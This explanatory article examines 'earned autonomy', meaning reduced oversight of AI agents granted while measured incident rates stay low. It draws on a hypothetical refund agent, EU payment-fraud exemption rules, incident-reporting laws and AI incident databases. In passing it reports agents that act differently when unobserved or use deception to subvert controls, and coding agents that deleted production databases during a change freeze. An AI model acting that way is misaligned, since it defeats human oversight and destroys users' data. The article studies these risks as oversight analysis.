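# Granting AI systems reduced oversight while their incident rate stays low

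## What earned autonomy for an AI system means

Under earned autonomy, people reduce their oversight of a system because of its good measured record, and only for as long as that record stays good. Oversight means checks, by people or by other systems, that can stop, correct or later detect what an AI system does. The phrase was used earlier in British health policy, and similar rules are common in older fields, where payment firms, new drivers and factories can earn lighter supervision with a good record. More recently, researchers and companies have proposed the same for AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that can take actions, such as sending emails or moving money, as well as produce text.

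### A refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and hands them to an AI agent. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the returns policy and proposes an amount. At first, an employee approves every refund before it goes out. After some months with few mistakes, the employee checks only a random one in ten, and the rest go out immediately. If mistakes become more common, the employee goes back to approving every refund. Real proposals follow the same pattern.

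To turn this habit into a rule, the shop has to settle eight things.

| Part of the rule | Meaning | The shop's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event that the rule counts against the system | A proposed refund of the wrong amount, or to someone with no right to it |
| Exposure | The amount of activity that forms the denominator, such as tasks, miles or money handled | Refunds proposed |
| Measurement window | The period or number of cases that the rate covers | One calendar month |
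| Threshold | The highest incident rate at which oversight may fall or stay reduced | 0.2%, or 20 wrong refunds in 10,000 |
| Relaxation step | One defined reduction in oversight | From checking every refund to checking a random tenth |
| Revocation | The withdrawal of reduced oversight after a breach of its conditions | Full approval resumes after any month above 0.2% |
| Restoration | The return of reduced oversight after revocation, on stated conditions | Two months of full approval below 0.2% |
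| Measurer | Whoever counts the incidents and the exposure | A finance team that does not run the agent |

The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure over the window. Twelve wrong refunds out of 10,000 in a month is a rate of 0.12%, well under the threshold. But an agent with a higher long-run rate could also make only twelve errors in a lucky month, so a careful rule compares the threshold with the upper confidence bound. This bound is the highest true incident rate still reasonably compatible with the record at a stated confidence level. At 95% confidence, the bound for twelve in 10,000 is about 0.19%, so the agent narrowly passes. With fifteen wrong refunds, the measured rate would be 0.15% but the bound would be 0.23%, so the agent would fail.

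An agent's incident rate can look very different depending on whether the unit of exposure is a step or a whole job. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, explains that if a job needs *n* dependent steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a twenty-step job succeeds only about 36% of the time, so a company that counted steps could report a 5% error rate for an agent that failed at nearly two-thirds of its jobs.

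The detection rate is the share of incidents that somebody notices and records. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that a reviewer stops before they take effect. A customer who complains about an underpayment raises the shop's detection rate but not its catch rate, because the underpayment has already happened.

### Arrangements that resemble it

Much of the writing on agents sorts them into levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its main claim is that the level is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent that can only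 call a calculator may have a lot if it runs unwatched in the background all day.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds the same distinction into a review procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may grant. They then choose a level based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. On the paper's scale, the refund agent starts at the third level, "eyes on", where people supervise a workflow. Sampling moves it towards the fourth, "mind on", where people set goals and limits in advance and no longer approve individual actions.

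A scale like this provides names for the steps by which earned autonomy relaxes oversight. It doesn't specify what should move an agent from one step to the next, so a company could assign every agent a level on its first day and never revisit it. Zheng and colleagues want permission to be able to rise and fall without a new capability assessment, so their procedure could take a measured record into account. But the record would then be one input to a judgment about risk, whereas under earned autonomy it is a condition that the agent has to keep meeting.

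Approval before release, by contrast, relies only on evidence from tests done before the decision, and the agent's workplace changes afterwards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists some ordinary changes, including database migrations, new data formats and updates to the software tools an agent calls. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to tell other developers how an agent behaves. A certificate would be a one-off approval if the body never reviewed the agent again, but it could become part of an earned-autonomy rule if renewal depended on what the agent had done since the last certificate.

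A rollout on a fixed schedule can look much like earned autonomy from outside. *From Determinism to Delegation* describes a common progression: shadow mode, in which the agent proposes and a person decides, then human checkpoints for consequential actions, then freedom within limited permissions. If the shop moved its agent to the next stage every four weeks regardless of results, the agent would not have earned its autonomy. Time is also a poor measure of exposure, since the agent might handle 300 refunds in four quiet weeks and 30,000 in the four weeks after Christmas.

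The shop might instead send every refund above $200 to a person and let the agent pay the rest. This is routing by risk, and it depends on the action rather than the agent's history, so an agent with no incidents in the past year would still need approval for a $201 refund. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) combines routing with something close to earned autonomy. High-risk or low-confidence actions may need explicit human authorisation, and human intervention decreases in stages as an agent shows consistent and predictable behaviour. The combination is sensible because the shop could keep a separate record for each band of refunds and relax oversight only in bands with enough cases to judge. However, Cheng and colleagues attach no incident rate to their stages, and they say they have neither deployed nor evaluated the customer-service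 email agent they use as an illustration.

### A borderline case: the constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. In it, the company commits to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". Another passage describes a system of checks in which the agency of AI expands incrementally as trust grows. Anthropic also says that trust usually comes from insight into someone's intentions and abilities, gained through direct checks, a track record or both.

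None of these passages gives an incident rate, defines an incident, sets a threshold or specifies a period for counting, so nobody could use them to work out when Claude had earned a particular freedom. They also don't describe revoking a freedom in response to a breach. But Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down, which would let the company take back freedoms whenever it saw fit, whether or not the incident rate had risen.

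The promise also depends partly on factors other than conduct, because Anthropic expects to extend autonomy as "infrastructure and research" allow it to trust Claude's judgment in more situations. A better method for inspecting a model's internal workings could justify more freedom even if the model's record stayed the same. By the definition above, the constitution commits Anthropic to extending autonomy as trust grows, but it does not set an earned-autonomy rule.

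The vagueness is reasonable. An acceptable error rate makes sense for refunds, because they are numerous and similar, and each mistake costs little. Anthropic's main worry in the document is that training may have given a model flawed values without anyone noticing, perhaps not even the model, and that this could lead to catastrophe. It would be odd to set an acceptable number of catastrophes per million tasks, and a low count of small errors might reveal very little about the risk of one.

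### The cost of checking everything, and the case for keeping control

If an employee needs two minutes per refund, approving 10,000 a month takes about 333 hours, roughly two full-time jobs. Checking a tenth of them takes 33 hours. Suppose labour costs $20 an hour, a wrong refund loses the shop $40, and the employee would stop eleven of the month's twelve errors. Approving every refund would then cost the shop around $6,700 to save $440, and every honest customer would have to wait for approval.

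That calculation leaves out the possibility of a sudden, serious failure. Customers might discover a wording that makes the agent approve any request, and an employee who reads every request would notice within the hour. Full review is partly insurance against such failures, and its cost seems excessive only in months when none occur.

Having an employee approve every refund protects the shop less than it appears to, because attention fades. At twelve errors in 10,000, the employee sees a wrong refund about once in 28 hours of continuous reviewing. In responses to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. People with approval fatigue have grown so used to confirmation prompts that they approve them without looking, so they provide very little oversight. Carefully checking a tenth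 of the refunds might stop more errors than inattentively approving all of them, but that depends on how far the reviewer's attention has slipped, which the shop would have to measure.

Researchers, AI developers and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety, and the meeting produced guidance on managing agents. Under this guidance, approval requirements can relax when agents demonstrate reliability, so that wider autonomy "is earned rather than granted by default". It recommends that developers use performance data to decide when to relax the requirements, rather than keep them at a fixed level. The guidance does not set numerical thresholds, and it acknowledges that governance frameworks and regulation have not yet caught up with this kind of autonomy.

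*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports on a 37-page draft that Microsoft intends as a guide to its model development from 2027. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Under these rules, the shop could still check only a sample of refunds, but a good record would not entitle the agent to reduced oversight. The shop could return to approving every refund at any time, without a reason, and the agent would have to comply. An earned-autonomy rule needs that condition because revoking autonomy is useless if the system can resist.

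*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and co-authors (2025), goes further and argues that the risks to people increase as people cede more control to a system. Its conclusion is about full autonomy, which a shop never grants if it always checks some refunds and can always stop the agent. But the reasoning also applies to smaller steps, because each relaxation of oversight cedes some control. A defender of earned autonomy therefore has to show from the record that each step adds little risk.

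### The argument in six premises

The case for letting a low incident rate reduce oversight can be set out as follows.

1. People can count incidents against exposure.
2. The record is long enough to bound the true incident rate.
3. People can reduce oversight, and restore it, before great harm is done.
4. The count is truthful.
5. The reward of lighter oversight favours safety over the appearance of safety.
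6. A record made under supervision carries over to operation with less of it.

An organisation that reduces oversight only while the measured incident rate stays below a suitable threshold will keep harm within the limit it has chosen.

Some of the premises are harder to satisfy than others. Incidents are easy to count when an agent issues refunds, because the shop's policy determines which amounts are wrong and the ledger records every payment. People can disagree much more about what counts as an incident when an agent gives advice or writes software.

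Even the shop needs a long record to show that its error rate is low enough, and relaxing oversight makes this take longer because fewer refunds are checked. Once the employee checks a random tenth, a month yields 1,000 checked refunds. If every one is correct, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still about 0.3%, above the 0.2% threshold. Getting below the threshold would take around 1,500 checks without a single mistake, or about six weeks. Under full approval, the shop could do it in one month, even with twelve mistakes.

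How much harm an agent can do before oversight returns depends on how quickly the rule restores it and on what the agent handles. If customers discovered wording that got them refunds on the first of the month, and the shop checked its incident rate only on the last, it could pay out as much as $400,000 at $40 a refund. Checking the sample daily would cut that to about $13,000, and the shop might recover some of the money. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes people can undo, with an agent that issues control commands to an industrial chemical process, whose effects people cannot undo. Revoking the second agent's autonomy may come too late, however quickly it is done.

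Undetected errors and poor incentives are separate problems, though both can make an incident rate misleadingly low. The shop's finance team may count honestly and still miss errors that nobody reports. A supplier whose fee depends on how many refunds the agent handles alone has a motive to lower the rate without improving service. It could have wrong refunds reclassified as goodwill gestures, or steer difficult customers away from the agent.

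The premise most easily missed is that a record earned under supervision will carry over when oversight is reduced. A careless definition of an incident is enough to make it false. Suppose the shop had counted only the wrong refunds that reached customers, and found twelve. If the employee caught 90% of wrong refunds, the agent had proposed 120 and the employee had stopped 108. If the employee had checked only a tenth of the refunds, they would have stopped about 11 of the 120. The other 109 would have gone out, a rate of 1.1%, which is more than five times the threshold, with no change in the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes the general point that a human who approves output before it takes effect serves as a backstop, and that AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because they had one. Their record in use therefore reflects the programmer's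 checking as well as the assistant's reliability.

Counting proposals instead of payments fixes that problem. It doesn't help with an agent that behaves differently when nobody is checking, either because the unchecked cases are of a different kind or because the agent can tell which cases are checked. The guidance from the Singapore meeting covers agents that malfunction or have been misused or compromised. It explicitly excludes agents that work exactly as engineered and competently pursue the wrong goals.

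## How payments law grants an exemption while fraud stays low

Under European rules that have applied since September 2019, a customer who pays online normally has to prove their identity in two ways. A bank or other payment provider may skip that check on payments it judges low-risk, but only while its own fraud rate stays at or below a figure fixed in law. The UK kept this exemption after leaving the EU.

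The identity check is called strong customer authentication. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), it requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The evidence produces a code that works once, for one amount and one payee. A thief who has only a card number will fail the check, but honest customers have to go through it too.

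Most of the regulation's exemptions depend on the kind of payment. For example, providers may skip authentication for contactless payments of up to €50, or for payments to payees on a list the customer has already approved. These exemptions route payments by risk, like a rule that sends every refund above $200 to a person. The exemption in Article 18, on "transaction risk analysis", also depends on the provider's fraud record.

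### Qualifying for the exemption

To be exempt, a payment has to meet three conditions. The first is a real-time risk check, in which the provider looks for six warning signs: abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual information about the customer's device or software, malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location for the payer, and a high-risk location for the payee. Any one of them rules out the exemption, however good the provider's record. The provider must also combine factors such as the customer's past spending into a risk score for each payment.

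The other two conditions limit the payment's size and the provider's fraud rate. The annex to the UK's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) shows that these limits work together.

| Largest payment that may skip authentication | Highest fraud rate for online card payments | Highest fraud rate for online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
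| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Each row shows a level of exemption and the fraud rate threshold for it. To raise its exemption limit from €100 to €500, a card provider must meet a threshold thirteen times lower. No exemption based on fraud rate is available above €500.

Article 19 defines the rate:

fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type

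The fraud rate covers 90 days and is based on the value of transactions, so one fraud of €5,000 counts as much as a hundred frauds of €50. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the funds, so a provider cannot lower its rate by recovering more money.

The rule compares the measured fraud rate with the threshold and makes no allowance for chance, unlike the tests that supervisors apply to banks' risk models. Chance matters little for a large provider. On €200 million of card payments a quarter, a rate of 0.06% means €120,000 of fraud, or 1,200 cases if the average is €100, and chance would typically change that count by only about 3%. A provider with €2 million of payments would reach the same rate with twelve such cases, and one extra fraud of €500 would add 0.025 percentage points. The articles set no minimum volume, so a small provider can gain or lose its exemption largely by chance.

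Providers calculate their own fraud rates, but an auditor must review the method, the model and the reported figures at least once a year. The auditor must come from outside the provider in the first year and at least every three years after that. In other years, the provider can use its own staff if they are operationally independent.

A card payment usually involves two providers, the customer's bank and the merchant's. Only the provider applying the exemption needs a qualifying fraud rate, according to *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks and payment firms. However, the customer's bank always makes the final decision. Even if the merchant's bank has an excellent record and wants to skip authentication, the customer's bank can insist on it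 or, if authentication is technically impossible, decline the payment.

### Losing the exemption and getting it back

Under Article 20, a provider whose fraud rate exceeds the reference rate must immediately tell its supervisor and describe how it will bring the rate down. If its fraud rate exceeds the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption for payments in the affected size range. It may resume after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified the supervisor and supplied evidence.

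Suppose a provider handles €200 million of online card payments each quarter and has been exempting payments of up to €250, for which the fraud rate limit is 0.06%.

| Quarter | Fraud | Rate | What follows once the provider has the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 | 0.050% | The exemption continues |
| 2 | €130,000 | 0.065% | The provider reports the breach and its planned remedy, and the exemption continues |
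| 3 | €140,000 | 0.070% | The provider reports again and stops exempting payments between €100 and €250 |
| 4 | €124,000 | 0.062% | The provider keeps authenticating those payments |
| 5 | €110,000 | 0.055% | The provider may resume after giving notice and evidence |

The provider keeps the exemption for payments of up to €100 because its fraud rate stays well below 0.13%. It drops one tier instead of returning to full authentication.

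Fraud rises at the start of the second quarter, but the larger payments keep their exemption until the start of the fourth. This six-month delay protects providers from losing the exemption over one unlucky quarter. The delay would be the same if fraud in the second quarter reached €2 million, or 1% of payments. The provider would have to report the breach immediately, and its real-time check would have to exclude payments that matched a known fraud scenario, but Article 20 would not yet require it to stop using the exemption.

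When the EBA has explained when providers must stop using the exemption, it has cited the two-quarter test in Article 20. Article 18 on its own looks stricter. It makes a qualifying fraud rate a condition of every exempted payment, which would seem to end the exemption after a single quarter with too high a rate.

### What the regulator had to clarify

Firms and supervisors were unsure how to calculate the rate, even with a formula. The regulation calls for a "rolling quarterly basis (90 days)", which could mean a calculation every day using the previous 90 days, or one calculation per quarter. The EBA chose one per calendar quarter in its answer on the *Transaction Risk Analysis (TRA) exemption*, reasoning that Article 20 counts consecutive quarters.

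This makes the rule simpler but slower, and it can miss a surge that spans two quarters. Suppose a provider's rate is normally 0.045% but rises to 0.07% from the middle of February to the middle of May. If volumes are steady, each quarter would average just under 0.06%, so the provider would record no breach. A daily calculation would have shown a breach well before the surge ended.

Fraud that comes to light after the quarter has closed, as card fraud often does, is harder to handle. A national supervisor asked the EBA whether to count such fraud in the quarter of the payment or the quarter in which the provider registered it. The supervisor warned that if providers used the quarter of the payment, late discoveries might never enter any calculation and the rate would be too low. It also thought that repeatedly revising old figures was hardly practicable. In *Criteria for selecting the operations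 to be included in the calculation*, the EBA nevertheless chose the date of the payment and told providers to reassess the earlier quarter when more fraud emerged.

The choice can change when a provider must stop exempting payments. If customers of the provider in the table disputed another €25,000 of first-quarter payments during the second quarter, the first quarter's rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.0625%. The first two quarters would then both be above the limit, and the provider would have to stop exempting the larger payments three months earlier. The EBA's answer gives no date on which a quarter's figure becomes final.

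Firms also asked whether they could calculate a separate rate for each band of payment sizes. The EBA said no in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*. A provider with a rate of 0.10% across all its online card payments may exempt only payments of up to €100, even if it has almost no fraud on payments between €100 and €250. Using a single rate prevents providers from qualifying on their best band alone. It also covers more payments, so chance affects it less.

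### How a low average can hide risky exemptions

The same calculation combines payments that went through authentication with payments that skipped it. If *a* is the fraud rate on authenticated payments, *e* the rate on exempted payments and *s* the exempted share of the total value, the rate that counts is:

(1 − *s*)*a* + *se*

Suppose a provider authenticates €160 million of payments, with a fraud rate of 0.02% by value, and exempts €40 million, with a rate of 0.20%. Total fraud is €112,000, or 0.056% of €200 million. This is below the 0.06% reference rate, so the provider can exempt payments of up to €250. Yet the fraud rate on its exempted payments is ten times the rate on authenticated ones and more than three times the reference rate. The less a provider exempts, the higher the fraud rate on exempted payments can be while the provider still qualifies. If exempted payments made up only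 1% of the value, their fraud rate could reach 4% before the overall rate passed 0.06%.

Using the overall rate is defensible because it limits total fraud per euro, which may be what a supervisor cares about most, and the limit tightens as the provider exempts more. In the first example, the provider's rate would stop qualifying once exempted payments exceeded about 22% of the total, if the two fraud rates stayed the same. But the overall rate can't show whether skipping authentication is safe, and a provider with very little fraud on exempted payments could lose the exemption because of fraud on authenticated ones.

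For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to average the rate of errors that reach customers across both checked and unchecked refunds. That average could be low simply because an employee caught the agent's mistakes. The sixth premise, that a supervised record carries over to operation with less supervision, needs evidence from the unchecked refunds alone.

Article 21 obliges providers to record fraud every quarter, with separate figures for authenticated payments and each exemption, and the EBA's reporting guidelines also cover data on exemptions. Supervisors can therefore see when the fraud rate on exempted payments is high even though the average is low. But Article 20 attaches no consequence to the rate on exempted payments alone. A stricter rule could require those payments to meet the threshold by themselves, and supervisors could check this with data that providers already collect.

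### What the fraud statistics show

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025). The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025), which produced the figures jointly with the ECB, put fraud in 2024 at around 0.002% of the value of all transactions. This rate is not comparable with the reference rates because it covers every kind of payment, including very large transfers between companies.

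Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reported from the joint study that fraud rates in every country were higher on payments without strong authentication. Providers widely used the risk-analysis exemption for online card payments, especially in larger markets. They are supposed to reserve it for low-risk payments, so one might have expected less fraud on exempted payments than on the rest.

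However, the comparison also includes payments that skip strong authentication for other reasons, such as contactless payments, transfers to trusted payees and charges that a merchant initiates. Fraud was extremely low on secure corporate systems but higher in some cases where customers paid trusted payees or moved money between their own accounts. Criminals may also target payments that skip the check, which could explain some of the gap.

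There is some further evidence that authentication itself helps. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Merchants' banks there are not bound by the EU's authentication rules, although cross-border payments may be riskier for other reasons. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* suggests that criminals may be exploiting exemptions, because fraudulent card payments outnumber fraudulent payments by other methods. This is weaker evidence, since people make so many card payments.

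The law firm also reports that fraudulent credit transfers rose 24% in 2024 to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion. The EBA and ECB warn that criminals increasingly manipulate customers into making payments themselves. A deceived customer will pass the authentication check. Strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but a provider can no longer assume that an authenticated payment is safe.

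### Changes under way in the EU and the UK

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, would still allow exemptions based on fraud risk and let providers authenticate any payment. The EBA would have a year after the law took effect to draft detailed standards, which would have to cover the conditions for a low-risk payment, the calculation of fraud rates, the division of fraud between the customer's bank and the merchant's, and audits. The EBA could use these standards to fix the problem of combined rates, but the text does not require this.

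The text is firmer on monitoring, as it would require both providers to screen each payment for fraud. A provider that failed to do so would be liable for the customer's loss, and it would also have to prove that it had complied. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) noted that the Council had adopted its position a few days earlier, on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to vote at that point, so the regulation was not yet law.

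For now, the UK has the same rules. The version of Article 18 in the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, sets the same conditions for the exemption, and the retained law on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* contains the same two-quarter and one-quarter tests. But the government has committed to revoking the authentication regulations so that the FCA can write rules focused more on outcomes. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) attributes the change to the technical standards, which reduced fraud but also caused burdensome friction for customers. According to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*, the FCA will take parts of the existing requirements into its own rules and guidance. Rules about outcomes could give providers more freedom in how they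 check payments, but the FCA would still need to measure fraud to judge those outcomes.

The Treasury also asked how the law should treat payments by AI agents, and whether its provisions on authentication, consent and liability need to change. Firms had until 6 October to respond, as Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services* (2026) noted. Later that month, PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA planned a framework covering agents' identity, their delegated authority, accountability and the execution of payments.

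### When the exempted party is an AI system

Payment fraud is unusually easy to govern with an incident rate. It is frequent enough for a large provider to see a change within a quarter. It is also measured in money, so a provider can add a €40 fraud to a €400 fraud and divide the total by the value of the payments it handled. People usually discover the fraud, and an account holder who notices a strange payment has good reason to report it. Under current EU law, a customer who has not acted fraudulently bears no loss if their bank did not require strong authentication.

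An AI agent that issues refunds comes close to these conditions, although a customer who receives too much has little reason to complain. Other agents are further from them. A company could count the mistakes of an agent that answers medical questions and handles patient records, but it would have no obvious way to combine bad advice and leaked records into a single rate. If the agent's worst failures were rare, the company might learn little about the likelihood of another from years without one, and a rule that ended the exemption only after two bad quarters could allow irreparable harm in the first.

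Late discovery would also be a much bigger problem for AI systems than for payments. A disputed card payment might change last quarter's fraud rate, but a security flaw in software that an agent wrote might stay hidden for years. Before anyone found it, the company might have relaxed its oversight several times based on an incident rate that never included the flaw.

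## What counts as an incident and how it becomes a rate

Payments law counts only fraud. An AI agent can go wrong in many ways, so whoever writes an earned-autonomy rule has to decide which kinds of event count as incidents before setting a threshold. At the refund shop, at least six kinds could count.

| Event counted | Example at the shop | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agent underpays a customer, who then misses a bill | Mistakes that happened to do no damage, and damage nobody reports |
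| Error | The agent proposes €80 where the policy allows €60 | How much each mistake matters |
| Near miss | The agent proposes €8,000 instead of €80, and the bank's payment limit blocks it | Narrow escapes that nobody noticed |
| Rule breach | The agent pays the right amount but reads customer files it had no permission to open | Bad results reached within the rules |
| Human correction | An employee changes €80 to €60 before paying | Mistakes the employee accepts |
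| Human override | An employee takes the case away from the agent or switches it off | Failures too fast to interrupt |

The rule exists to limit harm, but harm may be rare and slow to appear, so the count of harms can stay at zero while an agent gets worse. Errors are more frequent and appear sooner, but counting them requires a standard of correctness, which many tasks lack.

The last two rows measure the employee as well as the agent. If the employee goes from checking every refund to checking a tenth of them, corrections will fall by about 90% even if the agent hasn't improved. The rate of agreement with human reviewers has a similar weakness, since the reviewer and the system can make the same mistake.

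*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that could be counted in very different ways. An agent made by Lovable, a company whose software builds applications, wrote an access check with reversed logic, which let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Lovable could honestly have reported one error, more than 170 faulty applications, one data breach or 18,697 exposed records.

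### Serious incidents in law

Legislators mostly count severe harm. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, California Legislature, 2025) covers developers of the most heavily trained AI models and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists the same four (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*) but sets tighter reporting deadlines (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies instead to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its deadlines below come from a summary of the draft guidance written by AI CERTs, a certification company.

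| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour); harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
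| RAISE Act (New York) | The same four | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, with the same 24-hour rule |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |

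The two American laws set a very high threshold. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion of property, in a single incident of certain kinds. An agent could misdirect thousands of refunds without causing a reportable incident. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live business database during an explicit freeze on changes. On the facts they give, the deletion would not be reportable either, because nobody was hurt.

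An earlier text from the New York State Senate came closer to counting near misses. It defined a "safety incident" as one of several kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so the harm did not have to occur. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the article containing that definition. Of the four current categories, only the one about deception can apply when nobody has been harmed.

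The definition of a critical safety incident varies even within SB 53. The version in the whistleblower provisions, reproduced by FindLaw, includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage, but the version in another part of the law does not.

All three laws count the reporting deadline from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that detects few of its incidents will have little to report. Under New York's wording, a company cannot postpone the deadline by never reaching a formal conclusion. Companies have more time to prepare for the EU rules. A&O Shearman (2026) describes a revised timetable under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, which moves much of the work on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

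The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting. The reporting laws may serve that purpose well, but they don't produce incident rates. A report in California or New York must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to include how much work the model had done. California's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York will compile anonymised totals from 2028. If a total doubles, readers won't be able to tell whether the models became more dangerous or people used them twice as much.

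### Twelve wrong refunds, by count and by value

Even with complete records, the choice of exposure can change whether the incident rate is below the threshold. Suppose the shop's 10,000 refunds in a month total €1 million, and twelve are wrong. By count, the rate is 0.12%, as before, below the shop's 0.2% threshold. But one of the twelve is a €40,000 refund to a business customer who had returned nothing, and the other eleven are for €20 each. By value, the rate is €40,220 ÷ €1,000,000, or about 4%, twenty times the threshold.

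A second agent with the same workload might make 90 mistakes of €20 each. Its rate is 0.9% by count, which fails, and 0.18% by value, which passes. The shop will therefore relax oversight of only the first agent if it measures by count, and of only the second if it measures by value.

Measuring the rate by value seems to suit a business worried about losses, but it makes the rate erratic. Without the €40,000 mistake, the first agent's rate by value would have been about 0.02%, so its result depends heavily on a single refund. Measuring by value also gives little weight to customers with small claims, who may need the money more. The shop could require the agent to pass both tests, or keep very large refunds away from the agent and count the rest.

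### 695 incidents and no denominator

A company with no incident record of its own can't take a rate from public databases of AI incidents. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University carefully tried to learn from two of them, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and their study shows why.

The databases together held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched them for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, which they checked against the original news reports. They excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure in how an agent and people interacted. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding what the user had asked for or a user having no time to stop it.

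They also coded each incident's autonomy as low if a person took part in each contribution the agent made, or high if the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. There were 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups, but they took different forms. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no real chance to stop it, 54 were at high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

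Nobody knows how many tasks people used agents for in each autonomy band, so the counts of 453 publicised incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy can't show that low autonomy is more dangerous or that high autonomy is safer than people fear. With 100 million tasks in each band, the rates would be 4.5 and 2.4 publicised incidents per million tasks, and low autonomy would look worse. With a billion tasks at low autonomy and ten million at high autonomy, the rates would be 0.45 and 24, and high autonomy would look more than fifty times worse. Wang and colleagues say their counts describe the public record, and they draw no conclusions about how common any failure is.

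The numerator is incomplete too. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their searches had not retrieved, they found 23 more incidents that belonged in the study. At that rate, the unretrieved records would contain about 230 more incidents, a third as many as they analysed. The databases also depend on publicity, which favours severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. An error that an employee quietly corrects will rarely appear, though a company deciding whether to relax oversight would want to count such errors.

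More detailed records would help. Neither database notes the agent's autonomy level at the time, how many actions it had taken since a person last intervened, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the harm. The study's two bands are also too broad for an earned-autonomy rule. A refund agent that needs approval for every proposal would fall in the high band, and it would stay there after the shop cut its checks to one in ten.

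One of the study's conclusions is that the same model doing the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between points of human involvement and whether people can reverse its actions. Any incident rate, public or private, therefore describes a model under particular working conditions, which is one more reason to doubt that the model's record under supervision would hold with less oversight.

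### Two ways to measure a driverless car

Self-driving cars have a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and regulators have required companies to report on them for over a decade. Some of the resulting rates are still much more informative than others.
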